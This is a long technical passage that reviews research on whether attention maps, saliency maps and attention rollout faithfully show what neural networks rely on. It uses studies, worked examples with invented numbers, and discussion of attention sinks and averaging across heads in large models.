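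Ray and colleagues measured how common this inference was. They had records of where people looked when answering the same questions, and defined a map's relevance as the rank correlation between the system's attention and the people's. A relevance of 1 means that both rank the parts of the image identically from most to least attended, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. Participants predicted a right answer more often when the maps were more relevant. Relevance was a poor basis for these predictions because it averaged 0.32 for right answers and 0.31 for wrong ones.

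The questions themselves may explain some of the link between relevance and people's predictions. An easy question about one large object could produce both a relevant map and a confident viewer, and the researchers did not test different maps with the same question. The maps also did not make people more trusting overall. When the system was wrong, people expected it to be right about half the time, with or without a map. The truck map may well have misled its viewers, but other maps seem to have helped about as often.

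### Adding a map of likely errors

To warn viewers about cases like the truck, Ray and colleagues trained a second network to predict whether the system would fail on a question. They used GradCAM, the gradient method behind the image maps in the previous section, to produce an "error map" marking the regions that contributed most to a prediction of failure. For the dump truck, the map highlighted the truck, which suggests that the system looked at the right object but processed it badly.

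Two more groups saw an error map together with an attention map. The table shows how often each group predicted correctly.

| What people saw | All questions | System right | System wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No map | 57.18% | 64.02% | 49.31% |
| Original attention map | 56.87% | 63.16% | 49.56% |
| Attention from one selected head, with error map | 60.00% | 59.53% | 60.42% |
| Attention map trained to look human, with error map | 60.13% | 65.21% | 55.06% |

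The third group recognised failures much more often than people without maps, but it also doubted more of the right answers, so part of its gain on wrong answers came from being more suspicious in general. Averaging the last two columns of the table removes most of this effect and gives about 57% without maps and 60% for each group with error maps. People with error maps were therefore about 3 percentage points better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the abstract describes the improvement as 30%. This estimate is somewhat uncertain because five people judged each question and their answers were not independent.

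The results can't be attributed entirely to the error maps either, because both groups that saw them also saw new attention maps. The original map averaged the weights of all 12 heads in the last layer. For the third group, the researchers instead used the single head whose relevance differed most between right and wrong answers (0.35 against 0.31). The fourth group's map came from the second network, which had learned to imitate where people look, so it did not directly show the system's own attention weights. Nobody saw an error map alone or next to the original attention map.

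The second network predicted failures correctly about 70% of the time, 10 percentage points more often than the people who looked at pictures made from it. A plain message such as "this answer is probably wrong" might have helped more than the pictures, but no group received one.

Ray and colleagues say they wanted helpful maps rather than faithful ones. Their measure of helpfulness compares the relevance of maps for right and wrong answers. As an extreme example, they made an artificial map that put a spot in the centre of the image when the second network expected a right answer, and random spots otherwise. It scored 14.51, while no real attention map reached 4. Such a map could warn people that an answer may be wrong, but it contains no information about which parts of the image the system attended to.

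### The dispute over faithfulness

A viewer who trusts the truck map assumes that it shows what the system used. Researchers have disputed this assumption since Jain and Wallace tested it on text in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). The paper mostly used recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and gave each word a single attention weight, much like the occupation classifier of De-Arteaga and colleagues. These networks are now rarely used, but the arguments still shape how people discuss attention in transformers.

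In their first test, Jain and Wallace compared the unaltered attention weights with two other scores of a word's importance: the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word, and the change in the output when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For film reviews, attention had an average tau of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with deletion. For posts about hockey and baseball, both values were close to 0.1. The gradient and deletion scores usually agreed with each other more than either did with attention.

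In the second test, they kept the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. One review contained the phrase "what a waste of time". The network put much of its attention on "waste" and gave the review a score of 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative. With most of the weight on "was" instead, the score was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights typically changed the score by only 0.006.

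Jain and Wallace concluded that nobody can say the network classified the review as negative because it attended to "waste". Hospital records of patients with diabetes were among the exceptions. In those records, a few words almost determined the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the output. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that gradients are not a definitive account of how a network works, and that the many irrelevant words in a text might lower the correlations.

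Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first test but objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and chosen new ones separately for every text, so a trained network might never produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found it unsurprising that many combinations of weights give the same result when a network reduces an average of 179 tokens to one number. They argued that even if several explanations are possible, each can still be *an* explanation.

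The researchers first tested whether the networks needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. On two news tasks, this made almost no difference, so the attention weights could hardly explain the network's success there. They also trained eight ordinary networks from different random starting values. On some hospital records, the weights varied considerably between these networks, even though nobody was trying to change them. A reviewer could therefore see a different attention map after a routine retraining.

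Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the weights from the recurrent network and gave them to a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help the simpler network. For comparison, they also trained whole alternative networks to use very different attention weights but make nearly the same predictions as the original, and tried those weights in the simpler network. The table shows F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms.

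| Task | Original network | Simpler network, equal weights | Simpler network, original weights | Simpler network, alternative weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.775 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentences about films | 0.831 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every task, while the alternative weights did badly on all but one, so ordinary training puts attention on informative words. But this is evidence about which words are useful for the task, and a reviewer wants to know which words this particular network used. The alternative network for full film reviews scored 0.905, as good as the original, with very different weights. Two networks can therefore behave almost identically while their displays suggest different reasons.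 Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this and say it should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful interpretation.

Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) reviewed the work that followed in *Is Attention Explanation?* and reported that Neely and colleagues (2021) found only slight agreement among several explanation methods, including LIME and integrated gradients. This weakens Jain and Wallace's first test, which both sides had accepted, because low agreement with another method is not much of a fault when the methods disagree among themselves. However, Serrano and Smith (2019) found that removing the words with the most attention flipped fewer decisions than removing those with the largest gradients.

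The answer also depends on the task and the network. Vashishth and colleagues (2019) report that changing the attention weights has little effect when a recurrent network classifies a single text, but considerably worsens performance in translation, in tasks that compare two texts, and in networks that use self-attention, such as transformers. Attention seems to be more informative in those cases, but even a weight that affects the output doesn't measure how much one input word affects it.

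Bibal and colleagues distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, which people find convincing. People can judge a display's plausibility by looking at it, but not its faithfulness. Developers can make a biased model's attention weights look harmless, and such displays have misled people into believing the model was unbiased.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both original positions rest mainly on experiments rather than theory. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention are wrong. They isolate a part of the attention matrix, "efficient attention", and report that it has a causal role in the output on tasks that need context. If they are right, an attention map should show that part instead of the raw weights.

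In the deletion test in *AnswerMap*, which used a newer model, attention beat random selection on only one of the two kinds of question. This fits the view that attention is more faithful on some tasks than on others, but it doesn't show whether a person can tell from the map which kind of case they are looking at.

### A perfect reading and a false conclusion

Suppose a company uses a small recurrent network to screen job applications and shortlists anyone with a score above 50%. A reviewer wants to know whether gender affects the decision. The display for "She taught physics" shows a bar for each word with its attention weight printed beside it: 0.05 for "She", 0.15 for "taught" and 0.80 for "physics". The reviewer reads all three weights correctly and concludes that gender accounts for at most 5% of the decision.

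The network multiplies each weight by a value computed for that position in the sentence and adds the results. Positive values favour the applicant. The table shows these values for the original sentence and for the same sentence with "He" (all numbers are invented).

| Position | Weight | Value with "She" | Value with "He" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pronoun | 0.05 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| "taught" | 0.15 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
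| "physics" | 0.80 | −0.5 | 0.7 |

For the woman, the total is

0.05 × (−1.0) + 0.15 × (−0.6) + 0.80 × (−0.5) = −0.54

and for the man it is

0.05 × 1.0 + 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.80 × 0.7 = 0.67

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−total)) turns these totals into scores of 37% and 66%. The network rejects the woman and shortlists the man, although the weights are the same and the two displays differ only in the pronoun.

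Changing the pronoun moved the total by 1.21, but only 0.10 of this came through the pronoun's own position. The rest came through the positions of "taught" and "physics". A recurrent network has already read "She" by the time it reaches "physics", so its value for "physics" also carries information about the pronoun. The reviewer took the 0.80 weight on "physics" as the importance of that word, but the weight applied to everything the network had stored at that position.

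Jain and Wallace suspect that this kind of mixing explains their weak correlations. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the average tau between attention and gradients for film reviews was about 0.65 instead of 0.37. Transformers mix information between tokens in every layer, so they can have the same problem. The invented numbers show only that the mistake is possible.

No improvement to the bars would help this reviewer, but replacing "She" with "He" and running the network again would reveal the problem at once. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested their classifier this way.

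### Looking for a planted flaw

Importance scores have exposed flaws in some well-known cases. In 2016, the researchers who introduced LIME used it to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, but they already knew about the snow. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether people can find a flaw that nobody has told them about.

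To plant a flaw in a classifier, the researchers added a cue to all the training images of one class. In one case, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that the classifier could predict this age group from the tag instead of the bones. Their other cues were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To confirm without using any map that a classifier relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the classifier had put in other classes and counted how many switched to the class trained with the cue. They called a classifier flawed if more than 85% switched and sound if fewer than 10% did.

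The user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They judged classifiers of dog breeds and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend each one for use. The researchers warned some participants about possible planted cues. A control group saw only the predictions, while the others also saw one of three explanations:

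- a saliency map from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over several noisy copies of the image
- scores from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as "hospital tag"
- the training images that had influenced the prediction most

The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Flawed, no warning | Flawed, warning |
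| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that was warned and saw concept scores clearly rejected the flawed classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective for people who did not know about the cue. That is fair if a reviewer has to reject the model, but the saliency maps seem to have raised some doubt, though not enough for most people to act on it. Without a warning, people who saw the maps gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 3 and the sound one a 4, while people without explanations gave both a 4.

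Seeing the influential training images lowered people's ratings of the flawed classifier by the same amount, but it also lowered their ratings of the sound one. Without the sound classifier for comparison, people who were just more suspicious in general would have seemed able to find flaws.

The difficulty comes partly from the saliency maps themselves. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. For dog photographs with a tag, gradient maps scored 0.71 for the flawed classifier and 0.76 for the sound one, which ignored the tag. Even someone who read these maps perfectly could therefore have judged the wrong classifier to be flawed. For the hand X-rays, the maps separated the two classifiers a little better, scoring 0.65 for the flawed one and 0.56 for the sound one.

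A map also can't show a cue that isn't in the image. To find the hospital tag, a reviewer has to choose an X-ray with a tag and look at the map for the right age group. That is easy for someone who already suspects the tag, but other people have no reason to choose that image. The background blur was even harder to find, because the maps did not reliably mark it even when the researchers knew where to look.

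Something similar probably holds for text. The word "she" is a visible cue, like the tag, and a reviewer can check whether it is coloured. Writing style is more like the blur, because it is spread over a whole application. Bastings and colleagues (2021) tested importance scores on text classifiers with planted cues and found that the scores' success depended on the task, the cue and the dataset.

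The ratings don't show what share of people found the flaw. The 2022 study follows the design of *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), by some of the same researchers, which also asked people to assess dog-breed classifiers. The 2020 study had 54 participants and five kinds of classifier.

Another design would measure how often people detect a flawed model. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a test in which people see explanations for two models that are about equally accurate, only one of which has a bug. The result is the share of people who choose the model without the bug, and guessing would give 50%. If reviewers judge one model at a time, a team also has to count false alarms. For example, reviewers who flagged 80% of flawed models and 70% of sound ones would be doing only slightly better than chance (invented figures).

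### Plausible maps and reliance

Adebayo and colleagues' participants judged whole classifiers. In everyday use, a person repeatedly decides whether to accept a single answer, and a convincing map might lead them to accept too many. Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention*, studied this with two tasks in which people used an image classifier to help them judge whether a body shape was normal or obese, or whether a face was awake or drowsy. The heatmaps came from GradCAM, not from attention weights, although the paper calls them "AI attention".

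For each task, the researchers trained one classifier to produce heatmaps that people would find easy to interpret and another to produce heatmaps they would find hard. They removed the image backgrounds for the first classifier because classifiers had otherwise tended to focus on marginal details. In a first experiment, 129 people rated how well they could interpret the maps. The researchers kept the 50 highest-rated maps from the first classifier and the 50 lowest-rated maps from the second.

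These ratings measured plausibility rather than faithfulness. A map that highlights the background may look strange because the classifier used the background, and in that case the viewer has good reason to trust the classifier less.

In the main experiment, 209 people judged 50 images each and saw plausible maps, implausible maps or none. Some chose whether to leave the decision to the classifier before seeing its answer (reliance). Others accepted or rejected the answer after seeing it (compliance). After every ten images, participants rated how reliable and competent the classifier seemed (cognitive trust) and how secure and comfortable they felt with it (emotional trust).

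The clearest effect was in the drowsiness task, which people found harder. Among those who accepted or rejected answers, both kinds of trust were higher when the maps were more plausible. The paper's results and discussion sections are inconsistent about which task showed some of the other effects, so those are hard to use.

More trust did not lead to more use of the classifier. Maehigashi and colleagues report no direct effect of the maps on reliance or compliance, and in the drowsiness task, people with higher cognitive trust delegated less and accepted fewer of the classifier's answers. They suggest that the instructions caused this. They had told participants the classifier would learn from their answers, so people who thought it capable may have wanted to teach it. The experiment did not test that explanation, and it can't show how people would use a system they believed was finished.

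The paper also states that simply displaying heatmaps lowered trust in the harder task. This is weaker than it sounds. The statistical model contained two effects of the maps:

effect on trust = a × (1 if there was a map, otherwise 0) + b × plausibility rating

In the drowsiness task where people accepted or rejected answers, the estimated effect of a map on trust was negative at a plausibility rating of 0 and rose with plausibility. The rating scale started at 1, so no map could be rated 0, and a plausible enough map could cancel the loss of trust or even turn it into a gain. The results are less certain than the paper suggests, because the analysis counted each person's five blocks of images as separate data points.

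In the first experiment, people were more accurate than the classifiers in both tasks, so rejecting many of the classifiers' answers was often sensible. The researchers analyzed how often people used the classifier, but not whether they used it on the right images, which matters more to a reviewer than overall trust. If attention maps look equally relevant for right and wrong answers, as they nearly did for Ray and colleagues, a more plausible map will raise trust in both.

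## What one picture leaves out of a large model's attention

In several of the experiments described so far, the researchers averaged the attention weights across the heads of a model's last layer, which left one number per word or image region. Two different sets of weights can then produce the same picture, and viewers cannot tell which set produced it. This information is lost before anyone looks at the picture, so the loss is separate from reading error.

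### Counting the weights

In a model that generates text from left to right, the first token has one weight in each head, the second has two and the nth has n. One head therefore computes 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 weights, and the whole model computes

number of weights = layers × heads per layer × n(n + 1)/2

Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. For a text of 1,000 tokens, each head computes 500,500 weights, and the 1,024 heads together compute about 512 million. A 3840 by 2160 screen has 8.3 million pixels, so drawing each weight as one pixel would take 62 screens, not including space for the text itself.

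Newer models are larger and accept much longer texts. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 93 layers, 96 heads and a maximum length of 1,048,576 tokens for this open-weight model, which the company Moonshot released in July 2026. Only 24 of the layers compute a weight for every earlier token. For a text of the maximum length, the formula gives about 1.3 quadrillion weights in those 24 layers. Applying it to all 93 would give 4.9 quadrillion, nearly four times too many.

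The other 69 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which needs the same amount of memory however long the text is. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another model with this design, explains how such a layer processes each new token. The layer looks up the value its memory holds for the token's key, compares it with the token's own value and writes the difference into the memory, while older information fades. It keeps no separate key for each earlier token, so it has no row of weights to draw. Researchers could calculate how much each earlier token still contributes, but the results could be negative and would not have to sum to 1. An attention display of Kimi K3 therefore covers only about a quarter of its layers, and information about "she" can pass through the rest without appearing in the display.

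Moonshot changed the remaining 24 layers in Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026. Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that a learned component now selects up to 2,048 positions for each token, and the heads compute weights only for those. For the table, we assume that this version also has 96 heads.

| Model and text | Attention weights | Screens at one pixel per weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
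| Llama 3 8B, 1,000 tokens | 512 million | 62 |
| Kimi K3, 1,000 tokens | 1.15 billion | 139 |
| Kimi K3, 1,048,576 tokens | 1.27 quadrillion | 153 million |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 1,048,576 tokens | 4.9 trillion | 600,000 |

The selection makes no difference for a job application of 1,000 tokens, because every position fits within the limit. In a longer text, a blank cell can mean either that a head gave the word almost no weight or that it never computed a weight for it.

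*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that depart further from the formula, because they merge neighbouring tokens into blocks before the heads compute any weights. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of these models, 20 of the 41 layers with long-range attention use blocks of 128 tokens, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). A 1,000-token application fills seven of these blocks, so a single weight covers "she" and 127 of its neighbours. The heads also compute separate weights for the most recent tokens, but those don't include a "she" near the beginning. A designer can't divide a block's weight fairly among its words, because the model mixes the tokens in different proportions for each number in the block's vector.

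### What averaging hides

Suppose that two heads give the words of "She taught physics" the weights (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.90). The first head draws almost entirely on "She" and the second almost entirely on "physics". A picture of their average, (0.475, 0.05, 0.475), would show both words in the same medium tint, and a reviewer might conclude from it that the model connects the applicant's gender with her subject. Two heads that both had the average weights would produce the same picture.

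With more heads, an unusual one can disappear in the average. If one of 32 heads gives "She" a weight of 0.90 and the other 31 give it 0.01, the average is 0.038, which is almost white on a scale from 0 to 1. A tool could preserve the 0.90 by showing the highest weight instead, but the reviewer would not know whether one head or all 32 had it.

An average also counts every head equally, although some matter much less to the output. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing heads with a lot of attention on the start marker, one at a time, had little effect on the model's performance on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. If half of a layer's heads put nearly all their attention on the marker, they roughly halve the average weight of every other word, even though they contribute little to the output.

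Tools that average over rows introduce a different distortion. Suppose a tool colours each word by the average weight it receives from all the tokens in the text. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the first token can receive weight from all 1,000, but the last can receive it only from itself. If the tool divides every total by 1,000, words near the end look pale just because few tokens come after them.

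### How much attention goes to the sink

Attention sinks can take up a large part of a model's attention. In one model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across all layers, and 83% in one of them. Qiu and colleagues published these measurements in 2025, and Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) cite them in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*

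To judge such figures, a reader needs to know what share the first token would get if attention were spread evenly. Rizwan and colleagues use 1/160 for a text of 160 tokens, so a first-token share of 50% would be 80 times the even share. But only the last token can attend to all 160 tokens. The second can attend only to itself and the first, so an even spread would give the first token half of its attention. Averaged over all tokens after the first, an even spread gives the first token about 2.9%, so 50% is about 17 times the even share. That is still a strong sink, but some of the dark colour in the top left corner of a matrix would appear even without a sink.

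Qiu and colleagues also tested a gate, a learned multiplier that can shrink a head's output. A gated head can contribute almost nothing without having to put its attention on the first token. The first token's share of attention fell to 4.8% when each head had its own gate values, but only to 30.1% when all heads shared one.

Kimi K3 has gates of this kind in its 24 layers with ordinary attention weights, but Rizwan and colleagues point out that nobody has published sink measurements for it. In their experiments, gating did not reproduce the drop, while changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink. Their models had about one million parameters, so these results are weak evidence about a model the size of Kimi K3. Still, they suggest that designers should measure the sink in each model instead of guessing from its architecture.

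DeepSeek-V4 builds the sink into the formula for the weights by adding a learned number to the total:

weight of token j = e^(score of j) / (sum of e^(score) over all available tokens + e^(sink value))

With the scores from the first example, 2 for "She", 1 for "taught" and 0 for "physics", and a sink value of 4, the weights are about 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. These are the same weights as when a fourth token had a score of 4 and received 0.83, but now no token receives that 0.83. The reviewer sees three pale words and no dark word to explain why they are pale. If the tool rescales the weights to sum to 1, it shows 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and a head that contributes little looks fully active.

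Sinks don't always form on the first token, so a tool that removes only that token can miss others. *BOS Summary* notes that models for images and text also have sinks on image patches that contain little information.

### Colouring the remaining words

Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.80, "she" has 0.06, "taught" has 0.03, and the other words share the remaining 0.11 in smaller amounts. The table shows how strong each token's colour would be on different scales.

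| Colour scale | Sink (0.80) | "she" (0.06) | "taught" (0.03) | Gap between the two words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, from 0 to 0.80 | 100% | 7.5% | 3.75% | 3.75 points |
| Sink removed, highest remaining weight in full colour | not shown | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| Sink removed, other weights rescaled to sum to 1 | not shown | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| Logarithmic, from 0.001 to 1 | 97% | 59% | 49% | 10 points |

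"She" has twice the weight of "taught", but the difference covers less than 4% of the linear scale. Many readers would probably see two equally pale words.

Giving "she" the full colour makes the gap obvious but hides how little of the head's attention the word received. A head with no sink and weights of 0.60 on "she" and 0.30 on "taught" would produce the same two tints. A note beside the text, such as "80% of this head's attention not shown", would supply this information.

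A logarithmic scale can show the sink and the small weights together. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) used one for attention matrices from StarCoder2, a 2024 family of code models. They trained a neural network to fill in hidden parts of the matrices. With the original weights, the network's reconstructions were corrupted because a few tokens dominated. With logarithms of the weights, it recovered the main patterns. This is evidence that the small weights contain patterns, but not that people can read those patterns.

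The logarithm keeps weights in the same order, as Katzy and colleagues note, but it changes what a difference in colour means. On the scale in the table, every doubling of a weight adds 10 points of colour, so the step from 0.03 to 0.06 looks as large as the step from 0.40 to 0.80. A viewer who assumes the colour is proportional to the weight will greatly overestimate the small weights.

Some weights are too small for a linear scale to show. Most screens have 256 levels of each basic colour, so on a scale from 0 to 1 any weight below about 0.002 looks the same as zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens gives each of them 0.001, so the whole text stays white.

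### Choosing one head or one layer

A tool can show a single head instead of an average, but then the reviewer's conclusion depends on which head they open. *Surgery* (2026) compares two heads in the chat version of Llama 3 8B and finds a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 but a weak one in the first head of layer 1. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that sinks consistently appear after the layer in which some of the numbers that represent the first token become extremely large. A reviewer who opens a late layer may therefore see one dark marker and conclude that the model ignored "she", while a colleague who opens an early layer sees colour on many words.

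The layer also affects how well the weights match the words' effect on the output. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a small transformer with six layers and eight heads per layer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, measured how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared these changes with the attention weights in each layer, averaged over heads. The table gives the average rank correlation over 2,000 sentences for these weights and for attention rollout, a method that combines a layer with all the layers below it.

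| Layer | Attention weights | Attention rollout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The attention weights in layer 1 were a fairly good guide to the words that mattered, but those in layers 3 and 4 were almost unrelated to them. Layer 1 may not be the best choice for other models. Most experiments with human readers used the last layer, where the correlation in this small model was only 0.29.

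Searching through many heads can also mislead a reviewer. Suppose that 1% of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B, or about ten, put a large weight on pronouns for purely grammatical reasons. A reviewer who looks for "she" in every head will find one of these and may take it as evidence of bias. A developer who wants to defend the model can just as easily find a head that puts little weight on "she". Reviewers can reduce this risk by choosing the head before they see the display, or by reporting how many heads they searched.

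### Combining layers with attention rollout

Attention rollout combines the attention matrices from all layers into one. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to its input, so a token keeps some of its own information whatever the heads attend to. Abnar and Zuidema represent this by averaging each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, in which every token draws only on itself. They then multiply the averaged matrices across the layers.

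Take a text of two tokens and a model with two layers. The first token can draw only on itself, so its row is (1, 0). In both layers, the second token has weights of 0.6 on the first token and 0.4 on itself. Averaging this row with (0, 1) gives (0.3, 0.7). As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains, multiplying the matrices adds up all the paths between two tokens:

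share of the first token = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51

share of the second token = 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

The term 0.3 × 1 is what the second token takes directly from the first in layer 2, and 0.7 × 0.3 is what it took in layer 1 and kept. A display of either layer alone would give the first token clearly more weight, 0.6 against 0.4, but rollout gives the two almost equal weight.

This calculation assumes that attention and the token's existing information always contribute half each, and that a weight of 0.6 passes on 60% of the attention half. It also averages the heads, so the losses from averaging remain. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) lists other parts of the transformer that rollout leaves out, including the value vectors and the layers that process each token between attention steps. Rollout also doesn't show which answer a word supported. *Architecture-Aware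 Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that the method produces the same map whichever answer scores highest.

In Abnar and Zuidema's test, rollout scored 0.71, much better than the last layer's weights at 0.29 but hardly better than the plain weights of layer 1. Its advantage over the last layer was much smaller on DistilBERT, a more realistic model. On 100 film-review sentences, the correlation with gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for the last layer's weights, so neither would be much use to a reviewer.

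These tests used models in which a token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in left-to-right models, rollout is biased towards the beginning of the text. With the same weights as in the example but 32 layers instead of two, rollout would trace only 0.7^32, or about 0.00001, of the second token back to itself. The display would show the first token in full colour and the second in white, although every layer gave the second token a weight of 0.4. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for how many tokens each token can draw on before applying rollout.

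"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each word to the output. It performed about as well as rollout in the last layer. But its computing time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the length multiplies the time by 16. This makes the method impractical for long documents.

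Researchers still use rollout. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) uses it for an image model with 12 heads per layer because maps of single layers may misrepresent how information builds up. That reason is sensible for an ordinary transformer, but 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers have no attention matrix for rollout to use. Kimi K3 also replaces the addition between layers with a learned weighting of earlier layers' outputs, as Rizwan and colleagues describe, so rollout's averaging with the identity matrix no longer fits.

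### The vectors that the weights multiply

An attention weight does not show the size or the content of the vector it multiplies. Kobayashi and colleagues propose correcting for size by measuring the length of each vector after the head multiplies it by its weight. Their measure can also cover all the heads in a layer together, but it leaves out the vector's direction, which carries the content.

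In an example with invented values, each vector has only two numbers. The first represents evidence for or against an applicant, and the second represents a school subject.

| Word | Weight | Vector | Weighted vector | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "She" | 0.40 | (−2, 0) | (−0.8, 0) | 0.8 |
| "taught" | 0.40 | (2, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 |
| "physics" | 0.20 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.2) | 0.2 |

The weighted vectors add up to (0, 0.2). "She" and "taught" have the largest weights and the longest vectors, but they cancel each other, so only the contribution from "physics" remains. If "He" replaces "She" and has the same weight but the vector (2, 0), the total becomes (1.6, 0.2). The applicant's evidence rises from 0 to 1.6, although the weights and lengths stay the same. Real vectors have many more numbers, so they are unlikely to cancel completely, but one number per word can't show partial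 cancellation either.

In models with gates, a display of the attention weights also leaves out the gate's effect on a head's output. A head in Kimi K3 could give "she" a weight of 0.90 and still pass on almost nothing because its gate is nearly closed. Multiplying each weighted vector by the gate before measuring its length would correct for this, but the display would still leave out the vector's direction.

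### Telling a loss from a reading error

To find out why a reviewer reached a wrong conclusion, a team can give them the exact numbers the tool plotted and ask the question again. If the answer improves, the reviewer had trouble reading the picture. If it doesn't, the necessary information may have been lost before the tool made the picture, or the reviewer may have made a wrong inference from the numbers. The table applies this distinction to some of the invented examples.

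| What the reviewer concludes | What happened | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "She" has an average weight of 0.35 (it is 0.475) | Reading error | Print the number |
| "she" and "taught" have equal weights (0.06 and 0.03, linear scale) | Reading error that the scale makes likely | Print the numbers or use another scale |
| Each head draws equally on "She" and "physics" | Loss through averaging | Show the heads separately |
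| The head relied mainly on "she" (0.06, sink removed) | Loss through rescaling | State how much attention the tool removed |
| "She" had no effect because it is pale | Wrong inference from a weight | Change the word and run the model again |

When rounding makes a weight of 0.001 look white, a reader who has only the picture can't see it, but the tool still has the number and can print it. Averaged weights can't be recovered from the average alone, because many different sets of weights can have the same average.

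A reading test like the one for audit teams can't detect these losses. Reviewers who report every average correctly get a perfect score, even if the average hides the one head that attends strongly to "she". Software can check for this without readers by comparing each word's average weight with its highest weight in any head. If "she" has an average of 0.04 but a maximum of 0.90, the software can mark the word and let the reviewer inspect the head with the highest weight.

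## How tools for many heads and long texts have been tested

*A Sentence-Level Visualization of Attention in Large Language Models* (Seo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) presents SAVIS, a tool for long documents. SAVIS keeps the highest weight across heads because an average can hide a single unusual head. The paper also compares SAVIS with two existing tools, which designers of attention displays rarely do.

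### One number for each pair of sentences

SAVIS scores each pair of sentences by the largest attention weight between any token of one and any token of the other, across all heads and layers. For two sentences of 20 tokens each, a BERT model with 144 heads computes 57,600 weights (400 token pairs in each head), which SAVIS reduces to one score. It displays the scores as a grid of dots, one for each pair of sentences, with stronger colours for higher scores. For a Wikipedia article of 50 sentences and 2,233 tokens, the grid has at most 2,500 dots, while a full token matrix would have about five million cells.

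A low score is much more informative than a high one, because it means that no head put a larger weight on any single token of the sentence, whereas one head is enough to produce a high score. In one example, the score between a model's answer and the sentence just before it was 1.0, and Seo and colleagues concluded that this sentence had affected the answer. It may have, but a head that always attends to the preceding token would give any two neighbouring sentences a score close to 1.

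An attention sink could mislead users in a similar way. *OPRA-Vis* (2025), which uses the same scores, describes a generated sentence as "primarily influenced" by the first sentence of the prompt, which contains the task instructions. The instructions may well have influenced it, but a sink on the first token would produce the same dark dot.

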